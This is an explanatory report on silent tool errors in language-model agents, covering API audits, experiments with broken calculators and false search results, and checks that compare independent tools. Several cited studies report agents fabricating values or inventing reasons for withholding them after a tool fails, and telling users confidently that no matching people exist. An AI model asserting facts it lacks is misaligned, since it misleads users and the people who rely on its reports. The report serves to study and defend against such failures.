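# Detecting silent tool errors in AI agents by comparing tools, modalities and repeated calls

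## What a silent tool error is and how it can be noticed

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools, such as search engines, databases, calculators, image recognisers and sometimes other models. A silent tool error is a tool result that is wrong enough to harm the task but looks like any other result and carries no error message. A loud error comes with a timeout or an error code, which signals that the agent has to retry or report a problem. The agent can detect a silent error only from indirect evidence, such as a second tool giving a different answer.

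In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with four requests they sent to a commercial people-search API (an interface through which one program queries another). The requests asked for people of a given seniority at companies of a given size. All four responses returned HTTP 200, the web's code for success, and none had an error field.

| Seniority | Company size | Results |
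|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

This vendor abbreviates vice president to `vp` and writes a size range with a comma. If a query spells the title out, the count drops to zero, which could be mistaken for a fact about the labour market. If the query writes the range with a hyphen, the count rises to 160,884, the same number the API returns with no size filter, because the server accepts the condition, ignores it and reports success. Li and colleagues think the large number is more dangerous than the zero, and they are probably right, because an empty result at least looks odd to a careful reader.

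### Where the error signal comes from

The harness is the program that runs the agent's tool calls. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments. The harness sends them to the server that hosts the tool, the server returns a result, and the harness adds that result to the text the model reads before its next step.

The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to tools. Its specification, *Tools* (2026), defines two ways to report errors. Protocol errors cover requests for an unknown tool, malformed requests and server faults. Tool execution errors cover problems such as a failed API call or a date in the wrong format, and they arrive as ordinary results with the flag `isError` set to true. The protocol's developer documentation, *Errors*, describes the flagged results as the ones a model reads and recovers from.

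Both channels work only if someone has written code that recognises the failure. A server that discards a filter it cannot parse, for example, never runs the code that would set the flag. The specification also lets a tool publish an output schema, a machine-readable description of the structure of its results, and recommends that harnesses validate results against it. For a weather tool, this validation can confirm that the temperature is a number, but not that it is the temperature for the right city.

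*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found that after a tool failure, agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Whether the tool's response signalled the failure explained almost all of the variation. Agents that received a signal reported the failure honestly.

An explicit error can also become silent as it passes through an agent's system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent in which a logging bug saved an HTTP 400 error page to a cache of news material. The downstream model read the error text as news and wrote the user an industry analysis about a platform crisis that had never happened.

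### What predicts a silent failure

Li and colleagues asked what predicts whether an API behaves like the people-search endpoint, rather than how often APIs do. The measured frequency depends mostly on which APIs are chosen. Their candidate predictor was how an API publishes its rules. A schema can list a parameter's accepted values, which lets software reject anything else, or the description can state them in prose, which only a reader can act on. In 2,501 public API descriptions with 721,320 parameters, 15.2% of the parameters had any constraint that software could check, and 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one constraint in prose that the schema left out.

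The team then probed live endpoints. For each parameter, they made a base call without it, a call with a valid value, and a call with a slightly altered value that a language model might write, such as a synonym, a plural or a different separator. They compared the results by total count and by the identity of the first five rows.

- If the altered call matched the valid one, the server had understood it.
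- If it matched the base call, the server had dropped the filter.
- If it came back empty while the valid call did not, they recorded a silent empty.
- Any other successful result meant that the server had reinterpreted the value.

They made the base call twice, because live totals drift. One query returned 3,216,043 and, two calls later, 3,216,042.

They scored 219 altered calls to 27 vendors. Leaving aside the ones that servers interpreted correctly, every one of the 111 calls that broke a machine-checkable constraint produced an honest error. Of the 61 that broke a prose-only constraint, 44 failed silently. (The appendix's breakdown by vendor adds up to 64 of 82, possibly because it keeps unstable endpoints that the main text excludes. The contrast survives either way.)

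Monid, the aggregation service through which the team reached the vendors, raised 110 of the 111 explicit errors itself, before the request got to any vendor. The result therefore reflects validation much more than the quality of particular vendors. A generic validator can enforce only what the schema states. The team discloses that it is affiliated with Monid. It tested only cheap read-only endpoints, so 44 of 61 should not be taken as the failure rate of APIs in general.

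Twelve language models then used some of these endpoints on ordinary tasks. One parameter's description gave a single example, "e.g. 'executive'", without listing the other accepted terms, and the models failed to use an accepted term in all 88 attempts. After the researchers moved the full list into the schema, the models failed in none of 89 attempts. Better reasoning would not have helped with the original description, because the accepted term for information security staff was `it`, which a search through synonyms of "security" would not find. Of 94 complete runs that ended on an empty result, 11 included a retry with a different value and none recovered. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it invented a figure, although a majority of the answers contained some hedge.

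### When a wrong result counts as an error

Tools are rarely perfect, and most imperfections do no harm. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, define an error accordingly. Let *o* be the tool's output, *o\** the output it should have given, and *d* a measure of the distance between them. The output is an error when

*d(o, o\*) > ε*,

where ε is a tolerance beyond which the final answer scores worse on the task than it would have with *o\**. Their example is a household robot whose object detector takes a tomato for an apple. If the task involves the tomato, that ruins it, while a mistake about the bread on the same counter costs little. The tolerance therefore belongs to the task as much as to the tool. A stock count that is off by one is fine for a market estimate and useless for deciding whether the last item is still on the shelf.

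Sun and colleagues trace errors to three sources. The **input** may be wrong, as when the model sends a search engine an ambiguous query. The **context** may be incomplete. For example, a robot cannot plan around objects in a cupboard it has not opened. The **tool** itself may be faulty, as when a search engine's database has gaps. If all three are close enough to correct, the output is within tolerance. An output can also be accurate when one of them is wrong. An API that ignores a filter still returns the right count if every record happens to meet the condition. The paper's formula is consistent with this, but its text says that an accurate output requires all three to be right.

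In practice, one error can have several sources. For example, `vice_president` is a wrong input, but the model chose it because the documentation, which is part of the context, never stated the accepted term, and a better-built tool would have rejected it. A builder can fix the input, the documentation or the tool. This is one reason to define a silent tool error by the result that reaches the agent and assign blame later.

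That question is one of the three jobs that Sun and colleagues set out:

1. **Detection**: recognise that something failed, and how badly.
2. **Fault assignment**: work out which tool caused it, and whether through its input, its context or its own workings.
3. **Recovery**: decide whether to refine the request (rewrite the input, gather more context) or replace the tool.

An explicit error message can do much of this work at once. Without one, detection is hard, and the other two tasks cannot start until the error is detected. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6–26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident fabrication, and traces the cause to the agent accepting the faulty data when it first sees it, before any retry.

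### Cues: comparing two results

This definition is hard to apply in practice because an agent that knew *o\** would not need the tool. Researchers can know *o\** in a test, as Sun and colleagues did when they gave models the output of a deliberately broken calculator, but an agent in real use has to find a substitute for it.

A tool's own confidence score can sometimes reveal an error, if the score is well calibrated. For a tool that is confidently wrong, Sun and colleagues suggest looking for conflicting evidence from different tools, disagreement between modalities (such as an image and a text), and inconsistent predictions over repeated trials or successive timesteps. In their experiments, a model judges the output of only one tool at a time, so the paper is better evidence that silent errors are a problem than that these cues detect them.

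Every cue compares the first result with a second one, *o′*, that should equal it if the tools work, measuring *d(o, o′)* in place of *d(o, o\*)*. If *d* behaves like an ordinary distance, then *d(o, o′) ≤ d(o, o\*) + d(o′, o\*)*. A gap wider than 2ε therefore proves that at least one of the two results is off by more than ε, though it does not identify which. Agreement proves much less, because two results can be close to each other and both be far from the truth.

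### How common silent errors are

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent each of 15 public research APIs an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered query, and two or three queries with a wrong filter name that an agent could plausibly use. Ten of the 15 answered at least one misnamed filter with HTTP 200 and exactly the unfiltered count. The worst case was ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, which returned 2,921,148, or 691 times the correct count of 4,225. At the other end of the range, the wildlife-observation site iNaturalist returned 18,185 instead of 11,212, a difference too small to notice by eye.

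Two other kinds of mistake also led to silent faults. Three APIs silently dropped a filter whose value contained a typo, such as a bad date. When asked for more records than they allow, 6 of the 14 APIs that could be tested for this returned a short page with no warning. In all, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one silent fault.

That figure counts APIs that respond to at least one plausible mistake without reporting an error, not how often agents get wrong results in ordinary use. On nine of these APIs, agents with correct documentation and no protection got 92.1% of counts right. When one filter name in the documentation was slightly wrong, they reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time. How often silent errors affect an agent therefore depends heavily on the quality of its documentation, and nobody has measured that across the field.

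Other audits find the same thing with different methods. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined 15 scientific tools in ToolUniverse, a collection of research databases wrapped for use by agents, and confirmed 91 silent failures by hand. It traced 52 to the APIs and 25 to the wrappers, the code that adapts an API for the agent. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. The paper defines silent failure broadly enough to include an API returning the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". Because the researchers wrote their test cases around suspected failures, the 91 cases show the variety of silent failures but can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

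Only Wu reports how long such failures stay silent. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in a single assistant, which went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Many were deployment or logging faults rather than tool errors in the strict sense. A person looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the 22 incidents, while thousands of automated tests kept passing during most of them.

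### Terms for judging a check

A check's **hit rate** is the share of faulty results it flags, and its **false-alarm rate** is the share of correct results it flags. Dip and colleagues gave a language model the results of extra consistency queries and had it judge whether each run was suspect. The model flagged 82.4% of runs with a fault (the hit rate) and 13.9% of clean runs (the false-alarm rate). Both rates are needed to judge a check, because one that flags everything has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

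A **transient fault** affects some calls but not others, as when an overloaded server returns half a list once and the full list a second later. A **persistent fault** occurs on every call of the same kind, as when an API ignores a misnamed filter. A **common-cause error** is one that two sources share because they depend on the same data, code or training. For example, two shopping assistants that read the same outdated price feed will report the same wrong price.

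Comparisons of every kind miss common-cause errors, which affect both sides in the same way. Repeating a call exposes a transient fault, but a persistent one gives the same wrong result again. Comparing today's result with last week's doesn't help if the fault was already there last week, and a photograph will match its caption if both come from the wrong product page. Dip and colleagues tested a check that sends related queries to the same API and sees whether the counts add up. They simulated an API that matches word stems when it should match exact values. The count was wrong in 32 of 36 tasks, but the check flagged none of the tasks because the related queries used the same loose matching and their counts still added up.

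Comparing results with one another also misses some errors because the tool itself worked correctly. One car-search API in the study by Li and colleagues describes its condition parameter as "used or new", although it also accepts a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested `used` in all 23 attempts and received plausible listings for the wrong kind of car. The filter worked and the listings were genuine, so only checking them against the user's request would have revealed the error.

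## What agents notice without help

Without any added check, an agent can compare a tool's result with the result the model expected. In the notation above, *o′* is then the expected result. This comparison needs no extra tool calls, so an added check is worth using only if it catches more errors or raises fewer false alarms.

### A broken calculator

Sun and colleagues tested this comparison in 2024 with a calculator that was always wrong. They generated 300 equations, each with three integers and two operators, such as 9 × (20 + 7). They showed a model each equation with the calculator's output and asked for the answer. They corrupted each output in one of three ways: replacing a digit (25 became 21), inserting or removing digits (25 became 205), or flipping the sign (25 became −25). In some runs, they also added a disclaimer to the prompt, warning the model that the tool could be wrong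 and asking it to verify the output.

| Model | No tool, best prompt | Correct calculator | Broken calculator | Broken calculator, with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 99% | 23% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 98% | 76% | 82% |
| Command-R | 63% | 86% | 16% | 14% |
| Command-R+ | 77% | 94% | 57% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90% | 98% | 84% | 90% |

Every model did worse with the broken calculator than with no calculator. GPT-3.5 could solve most of the equations itself, but it usually copied the calculator's wrong answer and often invented a justification. The paper's text gives the largest drop as 47%, but its results show a 63-point drop for GPT-3.5. The disclaimer recovered much of the loss for some models but none for Command-R.

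The researchers also tried giving the model a confidence score or a checklist of likely mistakes. These helped about as much as the disclaimer, but both relied on information a real agent would lack. The score came from comparing the corrupted output with the true answer, and the checklist named the kinds of corruption the researchers had used.

Because every output in this test was wrong, a model lost nothing by ignoring the calculator. To remove that advantage, the researchers ran a second test that mixed the 300 corrupted outputs with 300 correct ones. The models only had to accept or reject each output, so guessing would score 50%. Without a disclaimer, they scored between 62% (Command-R) and 92% (GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5). The disclaimer added 2 to 7 points. Warnings also made the smaller models reject many correct outputs.

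The larger models rejected most wrong outputs even for equations they could not solve. A model can detect an impossible sign or final digit without working out the full answer. The strongest factor in rejection was how different the wrong number looked as a string of digits, rather than how far off it was numerically. For all five models, the rejection rate dropped sharply once the correct answer passed a million, the range where people most need a calculator.

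### Silent faults in the middle of a task

Those models saw a single result and an equation they could often solve. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) studied agents partway through longer tasks. He took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose environments are small Python programs, including a file system, a trading interface and a travel-booking service. His harness injected one fault into a run, then let every tool work normally again.

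Three of the faults were obvious: a timeout, a missing tool, and a parameter that the tool rejected as if its name had changed. In the silent fault, the call succeeded but returned an altered value of the same type. A number might change by 20–60%, a list might lose an item, or a field might contain a different value. Another set of runs had no fault.

Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families made 1,920 runs. Kraishan dropped the runs in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent hadn't called the affected tool, and analysed the remaining 1,694. An agent counted as noticing a fault if another language model judged that it had treated the tool's result as a problem. That model read the tool call, the result and the agent's next message, without being told whether there had been a fault. Its verdict matched a human's in 85.9% of the 92 runs both had judged.

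Agents treated 91.3% of loud faults as problems, but only 58.8% of silent ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs where the call had succeeded. The silent figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 45.7% to 71.2%, but the gap is large. Apparently the agents were reading the error message and paying much less attention to the content of the result. They noticed the three loud faults at almost identical rates, between 91.2% and 91.6%, even though those faults call for quite different responses.

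In this report's terms, the unaided agent has a hit rate of 58.8% and a false-alarm rate of 26.8%. Its complaints are a poor alarm because, if one result in a hundred were silently wrong, only about 2% of them would concern a real fault. Dip and colleagues gave a language model extra consistency queries, and it did better on both rates, although on different tasks and faults.

Each model family contributed one model that reasons at length before it answers and one that does not. Across all four faults, the reasoning models noticed the fault less often (by 9.3 percentage points) and changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points), with no reliable difference in how often they recovered. The difference in noticing is clear within only one pair, Qwen. The measure may also undercount how often reasoning models notice faults, because it counts only what an agent writes. An agent that spots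 a fault and works around it without mentioning it is scored as having missed it.

Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. But two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time, because the models' actions vary between runs. The 60.4% recovery rate after a silent fault is therefore ordinary variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. This measure can miss harm from silent faults, because the harness altered only the value the agent read. An agent could tell a user the wrong account balance and still leave the account in the correct state.

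Agents recovered about as often when they noticed a fault (55.6% of runs) as when they did not (55.7%). This comparison mixes faults that are easy to notice with faults that are easy to recover from. For the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.5 times as high when agents noticed it, but the link weakened and lost statistical significance once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running.

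The fault cleared after one call, so an agent could have exposed it by repeating the call with the same arguments. After a silent fault, agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in 22.2% of runs, but they nearly always changed the arguments. They made three identical calls in a row in only 0.8% of runs.

### When the tool contradicts the model's memory

An agent cannot know in advance what a simulated bank account contains, so missing a wrong balance is understandable. Missing an error is more telling when the model already knows the right answer and the tool contradicts it. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 542 factual questions. Each model first answers from memory, guessing if necessary, then answers the same question again with a tool result that the researchers know to be right or wrong.

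The four instruction-tuned models in the main comparison were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When a model's own answer was right and the tool's was wrong, the model kept its answer in only 6.5–17.1% of cases. When its own answer was wrong and the tool's was right, it followed the tool in 86.0–93.1% of cases. The models also repeated the tool's answer in 78.4–86.0% of cases where both answers were wrong, so the high rate of following correct tools does not show good judgement.

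The same models declined to answer between 73.9% and 99.5% of the time when the tool reported that the service was unavailable. They did not react this way to wrong values. Two annotators read 120 responses to incorrect tool results, and none mentioned that the result conflicted with anything. In two of the four model families tested, a probe of the model's internal activations ranked the correct answer near the top while the model gave the wrong one, so at least some of these failures did not come from missing knowledge.

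The pattern is more reliable than the exact rates. Models kept 7 to 15 percentage points more or fewer of their correct answers when the instructions were reworded and the questions stayed the same, which was enough to change the models' ranking.

Memory has limits as a check even when something makes the comparison on the model's behalf. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven models the same questions twice, once using only memory and once using only tools. The two answers disagreed on 14.1% of questions for GPT-4o and on 83.2% for the worst of the small models. (The paper gives an average of 49.8%, but the plain mean of its seven figures is about 40%.)

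For GPT-4o, flagging every disagreement between the model's memory and its tool-based answer would catch about 42% of the wrong tool-based answers. The tool-based answer was wrong on 16.3% of all questions, including 6.9% where memory disagreed with it. The check would also flag about 9% of the correct tool-based answers. In most of the missed errors, memory and the tool gave the same wrong answer. These may be common-cause errors, since the same model both remembers the fact and writes the tool call.

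Cheng and colleagues also showed models the two conflicting answers and asked them to resolve the conflict. GPT-4o chose the tool's answer in 41.7% of the cases where memory was right, and the memory answer in 41.9% of the cases where the tool was right. That is only slightly better than chance, but much less lopsided than the behaviour in *MemToC*. The difference may be because the model could see its own answer written out, but this is only a guess, since the two studies used different models and questions. Sun and colleagues proposed a similar approach in 2024, in which the model writes down its answer first and then compares it with the tool's in a separate call, but they did not test it.

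### When a wrong tool is worse than no tool

Blindly following a tool is reasonable if the tool is usually right, so the harm from trusting it depends on what the agent could have done alone. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Don't Blindly Trust It* by running the same agent with the same prompt and changing only whether the tool returned accurate results, no useful results, or wrong ones.

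| Task and model | Accurate results | No results | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-page questions (HotpotQA), Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Multi-page questions (HotpotQA), GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking factual claims (FEVER), Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic word problems with a calculator (GSM8K), Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The HotpotQA scores are F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. In every row, the agent scored lower with wrong tool results than with none.

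The retrieval figures are an imperfect test of silent errors because the "wrong results" were paragraphs about other topics, and many of these were useless rather than deceptive. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, which suggests that it kept searching when it should have answered from memory. A fairer test used pages that were related to the question but lacked the evidence needed to answer it. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 with those pages, well below its 22.3 without retrieval.

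A transient fault is much less dangerous than a persistent one if the agent keeps searching. When only the first search returned misleading results, the agent's score rose to 39.1, close to the 44.8 it got from accurate results.

Zhang and colleagues also found that expressions of doubt did not reliably predict that the agent would avoid the error. Qwen2.5-7B hedged more in runs that later failed. Simple features of the first search were more useful, such as whether the title of the returned page shared words with the query. A small statistical model built on such features ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But it had no predictive value in runs where later searches could repair the damage.

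Rejecting bad results helps only if the agent has something to put in their place. The researchers added a filter that fetched each result twice and passed it on only if the two copies were similar. The filter never let a corrupted result through. With 70% of results corrupted, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 5.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8. Llama scored only 2.9 with no results, so it could answer little once the filter discarded its evidence. Qwen, too, benefited only on the questions it could answer unaided. The filter raised its success rate by 50 points on those 60 questions and lowered it slightly on the other 240.

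### Larger and newer models

Wang and Vemuri (2026) report in *When the Tool Decides* that better models did not solve this problem by themselves. They gave agents a classifier, a graph neural network that predicts a research paper's subject partly from its citation links to other papers. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the classifier for 97.6–99.2% of papers. Agreement rose from 60% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 98% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

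"Stronger" here means the larger models among several small ones from one family, and they were prompted to consult their tools. There was also some reason to defer, because the classifier was right on 30% to 71% of papers, depending on how similar a paper's neighbours were to it, while the agent without tools was right on 16% to 42%. The agent's mistake was to defer every time. The tool could also return a score that flagged papers it had probably misclassified, but in 83% of cases the agent made a single call and never requested the score.

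Choosing the best available answer for each paper would have added between 12 and 22 points to the agent's accuracy. Wang and Vemuri could not find a rule that came close to this gain. They estimated that even a well-designed rule, using signals such as the classifier's confidence and disagreement among neighbouring papers, would recover between a sixth and a third of it. The usual signs of uncertainty apparently lack most of the information an agent needs to decide when to distrust this tool.

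In other studies, larger models did not always defer more. In the calculator experiment, the stronger models deferred least. The one 70-billion-parameter model that Varlamov and colleagues tested kept its correct answer against a wrong tool only 21% of the time, but that was more often than any of the smaller models did.

In the most recent study, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three kinds of corrupted input: web searches, summaries from another model, and code output. When the false search result was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, agents repeated it in 68.0% of cases on average. When it was unrelated to the question, such as the number 11 as the chancellor's name, they still repeated it in 12.6% of cases.

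Trusting a search engine about current events is sensible, so Yang and colleagues also separately analyzed the questions that a model had answered correctly without searching. After receiving false search results, models no longer gave the correct answer in 56.4% of those cases. This happened even with facts that don't change. Without searching, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving doctored results.

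The researchers also tested four frontier models on a subset of the search questions: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four repeated plausible false results about half the time, and 33.3–40.0% of the time on questions they had answered correctly on their own. That is lower than the average for the other 14 models, but still far too high for a builder to rely on the model as the only check.

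Models have improved unevenly at noticing wrong arithmetic from tools. When a code tool returned corrupted output, Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted the wrong number on only 7.1% of the problems it could solve alone. GPT-5.4-mini did so on 49.1%, although it solved 93.1% of all the problems unaided. This is much the same failure as with the broken calculator two years earlier.

In Yang and colleagues' study, both sizes of Qwen3 adopted fewer plausible errors from all three tools when thinking was switched on. This does not flatly contradict Kraishan, who recorded what agents said about a result, whereas Yang and colleagues recorded what ended up in the final answer. Noticing an error does not always stop an agent from using it, since some agents questioned a result in their reasoning but still passed it on.

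### Telling the model to check

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, but the evidence on it looks contradictory. The disclaimer raised GPT-3.5 from 23% to 53% on the broken calculator. Kraishan told Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without thinking, to check briefly after every call whether the result matched what it expected. The agents noticed 60.6% of silent faults without this instruction and 59.6% with it, which is effectively no difference, and false alarms did not change.

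Kraishan suggests that his agents had to notice the fault while carrying out a plan, whereas the calculator models were asked to judge a single output. This is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because the disclaimer helped most when the models had to solve the equation rather than just accept or reject the output.

A more important difference may be what information the model could check the tool's output against. A model can recompute an answer from the equation itself, but the balance of a simulated trading account exists only in the tool, so a model asked whether the balance matches its expectations may not have any. Some of the corrupted values did contradict earlier information, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold, and a careful agent could have checked those.

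The wording differed too, since the calculator disclaimer said that the tool could be wrong, while Kraishan's sentence gave no reason for suspicion. Weak models also had more room to improve. GPT-3.5 gained 30 points from the disclaimer and GPT-4 gained 6. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and Kraishan tested only one sentence on one model family.

Later results roughly fit the idea that a warning works best when the model has some answer of its own. Yang and colleagues found that telling models to verify results made them less likely to accept false ones from any of the three tools, and barely reduced accuracy when the tools were right. Many of their tasks involved facts the models knew or sums they could do. On HotpotQA, where Qwen and Llama could answer few questions alone, Zhang and colleagues found that warning the agent its tools might be unreliable improved results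 by only 1.4 to 5.7 points.

A warning can also make a model distrust correct tool results. When Varlamov and colleagues warned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that the tool might be unreliable, it kept its correct answers 13 points more often but followed correct tool results 7 points less often. It also became 61 points less likely to abstain after an explicit error. Tests of such a prompt therefore need to include correct results and explicit errors as well as silent errors.

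## Comparing the answers of different tools

A model's memory is a weak check on a tool, because the model often has no answer and tends to abandon the ones it has. A second tool can provide a better check. Sun and colleagues give the example of a fact-checking tool that contradicts a search engine. Comparing the two tools' answers can reveal an error even when the faulty result looks normal. The comparison fails when both tools make the same mistake, which happens more often than their separate names and makers suggest.

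### Setting up the comparison

Suppose an agent uses a literature database to look up how many papers a researcher published in 2025, and its builder wants to check the count against a second database. The builder has five things to do:

1. Choose a second tool that can answer the same question. A database of medical papers is no use for checking a physicist's count.
2. Find out where each tool gets its data. If both databases import the same publisher's feed, a gap in that feed will affect both counts.
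3. Convert both answers to the same units, dates, entities and definitions. One database may date a paper by when it appeared online, and the other by its print issue.
4. Set a tolerance, which is the largest gap between the answers that does not raise an alarm.
5. Compare the answers in code and store both, so that someone can later work out which was wrong.

In the third step, it is easy to match a query to the wrong entity. Varlamov and colleagues list this as one of the ways tools fail, along with stale data and bad configuration. If two researchers share a name, two databases may each return a correct count for a different person. Searching by a unique identifier, such as a researcher's ORCID number, avoids this if both tools support that identifier.

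Two correct tools can still disagree. For example, the first database might return 14 papers and the second 19, because the second also covers preprints. The builder can avoid this by asking both databases for only articles from journals that both cover, and by comparing the lists of papers instead of the totals. Comparing lists also catches errors that cancel out in a total, as when a database omits one paper and includes another by the wrong author. Widening the tolerance to five papers would be a worse fix, because the first database could then lose five real papers without raising an alarm.

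The first section's rule, that a gap wider than 2ε proves an error, holds only if the same answer is correct for both tools. If one tool counts preprints and the other does not, their correct answers differ, so a wide gap does not prove that either tool made an error.

Numbers can also differ slightly for harmless reasons. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe an earlier project in which programs computed the same quantity in different orders, and rounding differences made some appear to have failed. For their own experiment, they gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers at limited precision. They also describe the Airbus A310's slat and flap controls, which run two programs on separate, unsynchronised processors. The system disconnects only if the outputs differ by more than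 a set threshold, and then only after a preset delay. An agent that compares two live price feeds faces a similar problem, since one feed may update a few seconds before the other.

### What a disagreement reveals

Suppose that tool A gives a wrong answer 5% of the time and tool B 8% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to be wrong when A is wrong. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. In 10,000 calls, the expected results are:

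| Outcome | Calls | Tools disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,740 | No |
| Only A wrong | 460 | Yes |
| Only B wrong | 760 | Yes |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 36 | Yes |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 4 | No |

Tool A is wrong 500 times, and the tools disagree in 496 of those cases, so comparing them catches 99.2% of A's errors. But the tools disagree 1,256 times in total, and A is wrong in only 39.5% of those cases. An agent that discarded A's answer whenever the tools disagreed would usually discard a correct one.

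Agreement is more useful here. A is wrong in one call out of 20 overall, but in only one out of 2,186 when B agrees with it.

The general formula for the hit rate is

*hit rate = 1 − P(B wrong | A wrong) × s*,

where the first factor is the chance that B is wrong when A is, and *s* is the chance that two wrong answers match. In the example, that is 1 − 0.08 × 0.1. The false-alarm rate is the chance that B is wrong when A is right, which is 8%.

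An independent second tool can therefore be quite poor and still catch nearly all of A's errors. If B were wrong 20% of the time, the hit rate would be 98%, but the false-alarm rate would be 20%.

The type of question also affects *s*. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the hit rate in the original example would fall to 92%. Two wrong six-digit numbers will rarely match unless the errors have a common cause.

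Now suppose half of A's errors come from a data source that B also uses, and B repeats them exactly. The comparison misses all these errors, so its hit rate falls to about 50%, even if it catches all the rest. A more accurate B would not help unless it stopped using that source.

A builder who watched only the alarms would miss this problem and might even conclude that the tools had improved. If B is still wrong 8% of the time overall and the remaining errors are independent, the number of disagreements falls from 1,256 to about 785, and the false-alarm rate falls from 8% to 5.6%. But when the tools agree, A is now wrong about once in 37 calls.

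### Programs that failed together

The first factor in the formula is how often B is wrong when A is wrong. Knight and Leveson tested whether this rate stays low when people build two systems separately. They studied N-version programming, in which several programmers independently write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method's predicted reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

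The researchers had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier project.

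Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities also failed together, so shared teaching cannot fully explain the common failures. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests, and program 20, from Irvine, failed all 323 of the same tests. If their wrong outputs matched, comparing the two would have missed all of program 8's failures. In that case, program 22 would have been a much better check on program 8, even though it was the least reliable program, with 9,656 failures, about ten times as many as program 20. It failed only 36 of the tests that program 8 failed, so comparing their outputs would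 have exposed at least 287 of program 8's 323 failures.

Some of the shared failures came from similar misunderstandings of the mathematics. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can test whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One affected program failed 231 tests as a result, and another failed 37, all of which the first program also failed.

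Programmers who share a misunderstanding can still write programs that fail on different tests. Four programmers assumed that they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when precision is limited. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 tests because of this fault, but it caused two or more programs to fail on the same test only eight times.

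Knight and Leveson concluded only that redundancy may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless. About 80% of the individual failures occurred on tests that every other program passed, so comparison with any other program would have caught them. This figure would be lower for most pairs, because one weak program accounts for about half of all the failures. Knight and Leveson counted failures on the same test as shared even when the wrong outputs differed, so comparison could also have caught some of the shared failures. The experiment covered a single problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, so the tenfold excess should not be applied to other tools.

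Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that the idea has become popular again because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to write. They have also made it easy to create two tools whose code comes from the same model. Such tools may have less in common than two copies of one program, but perhaps more than two programs by different students.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

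The other factor in the formula is the chance that two wrong answers match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for language models, which agents increasingly call as tools. It compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
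|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

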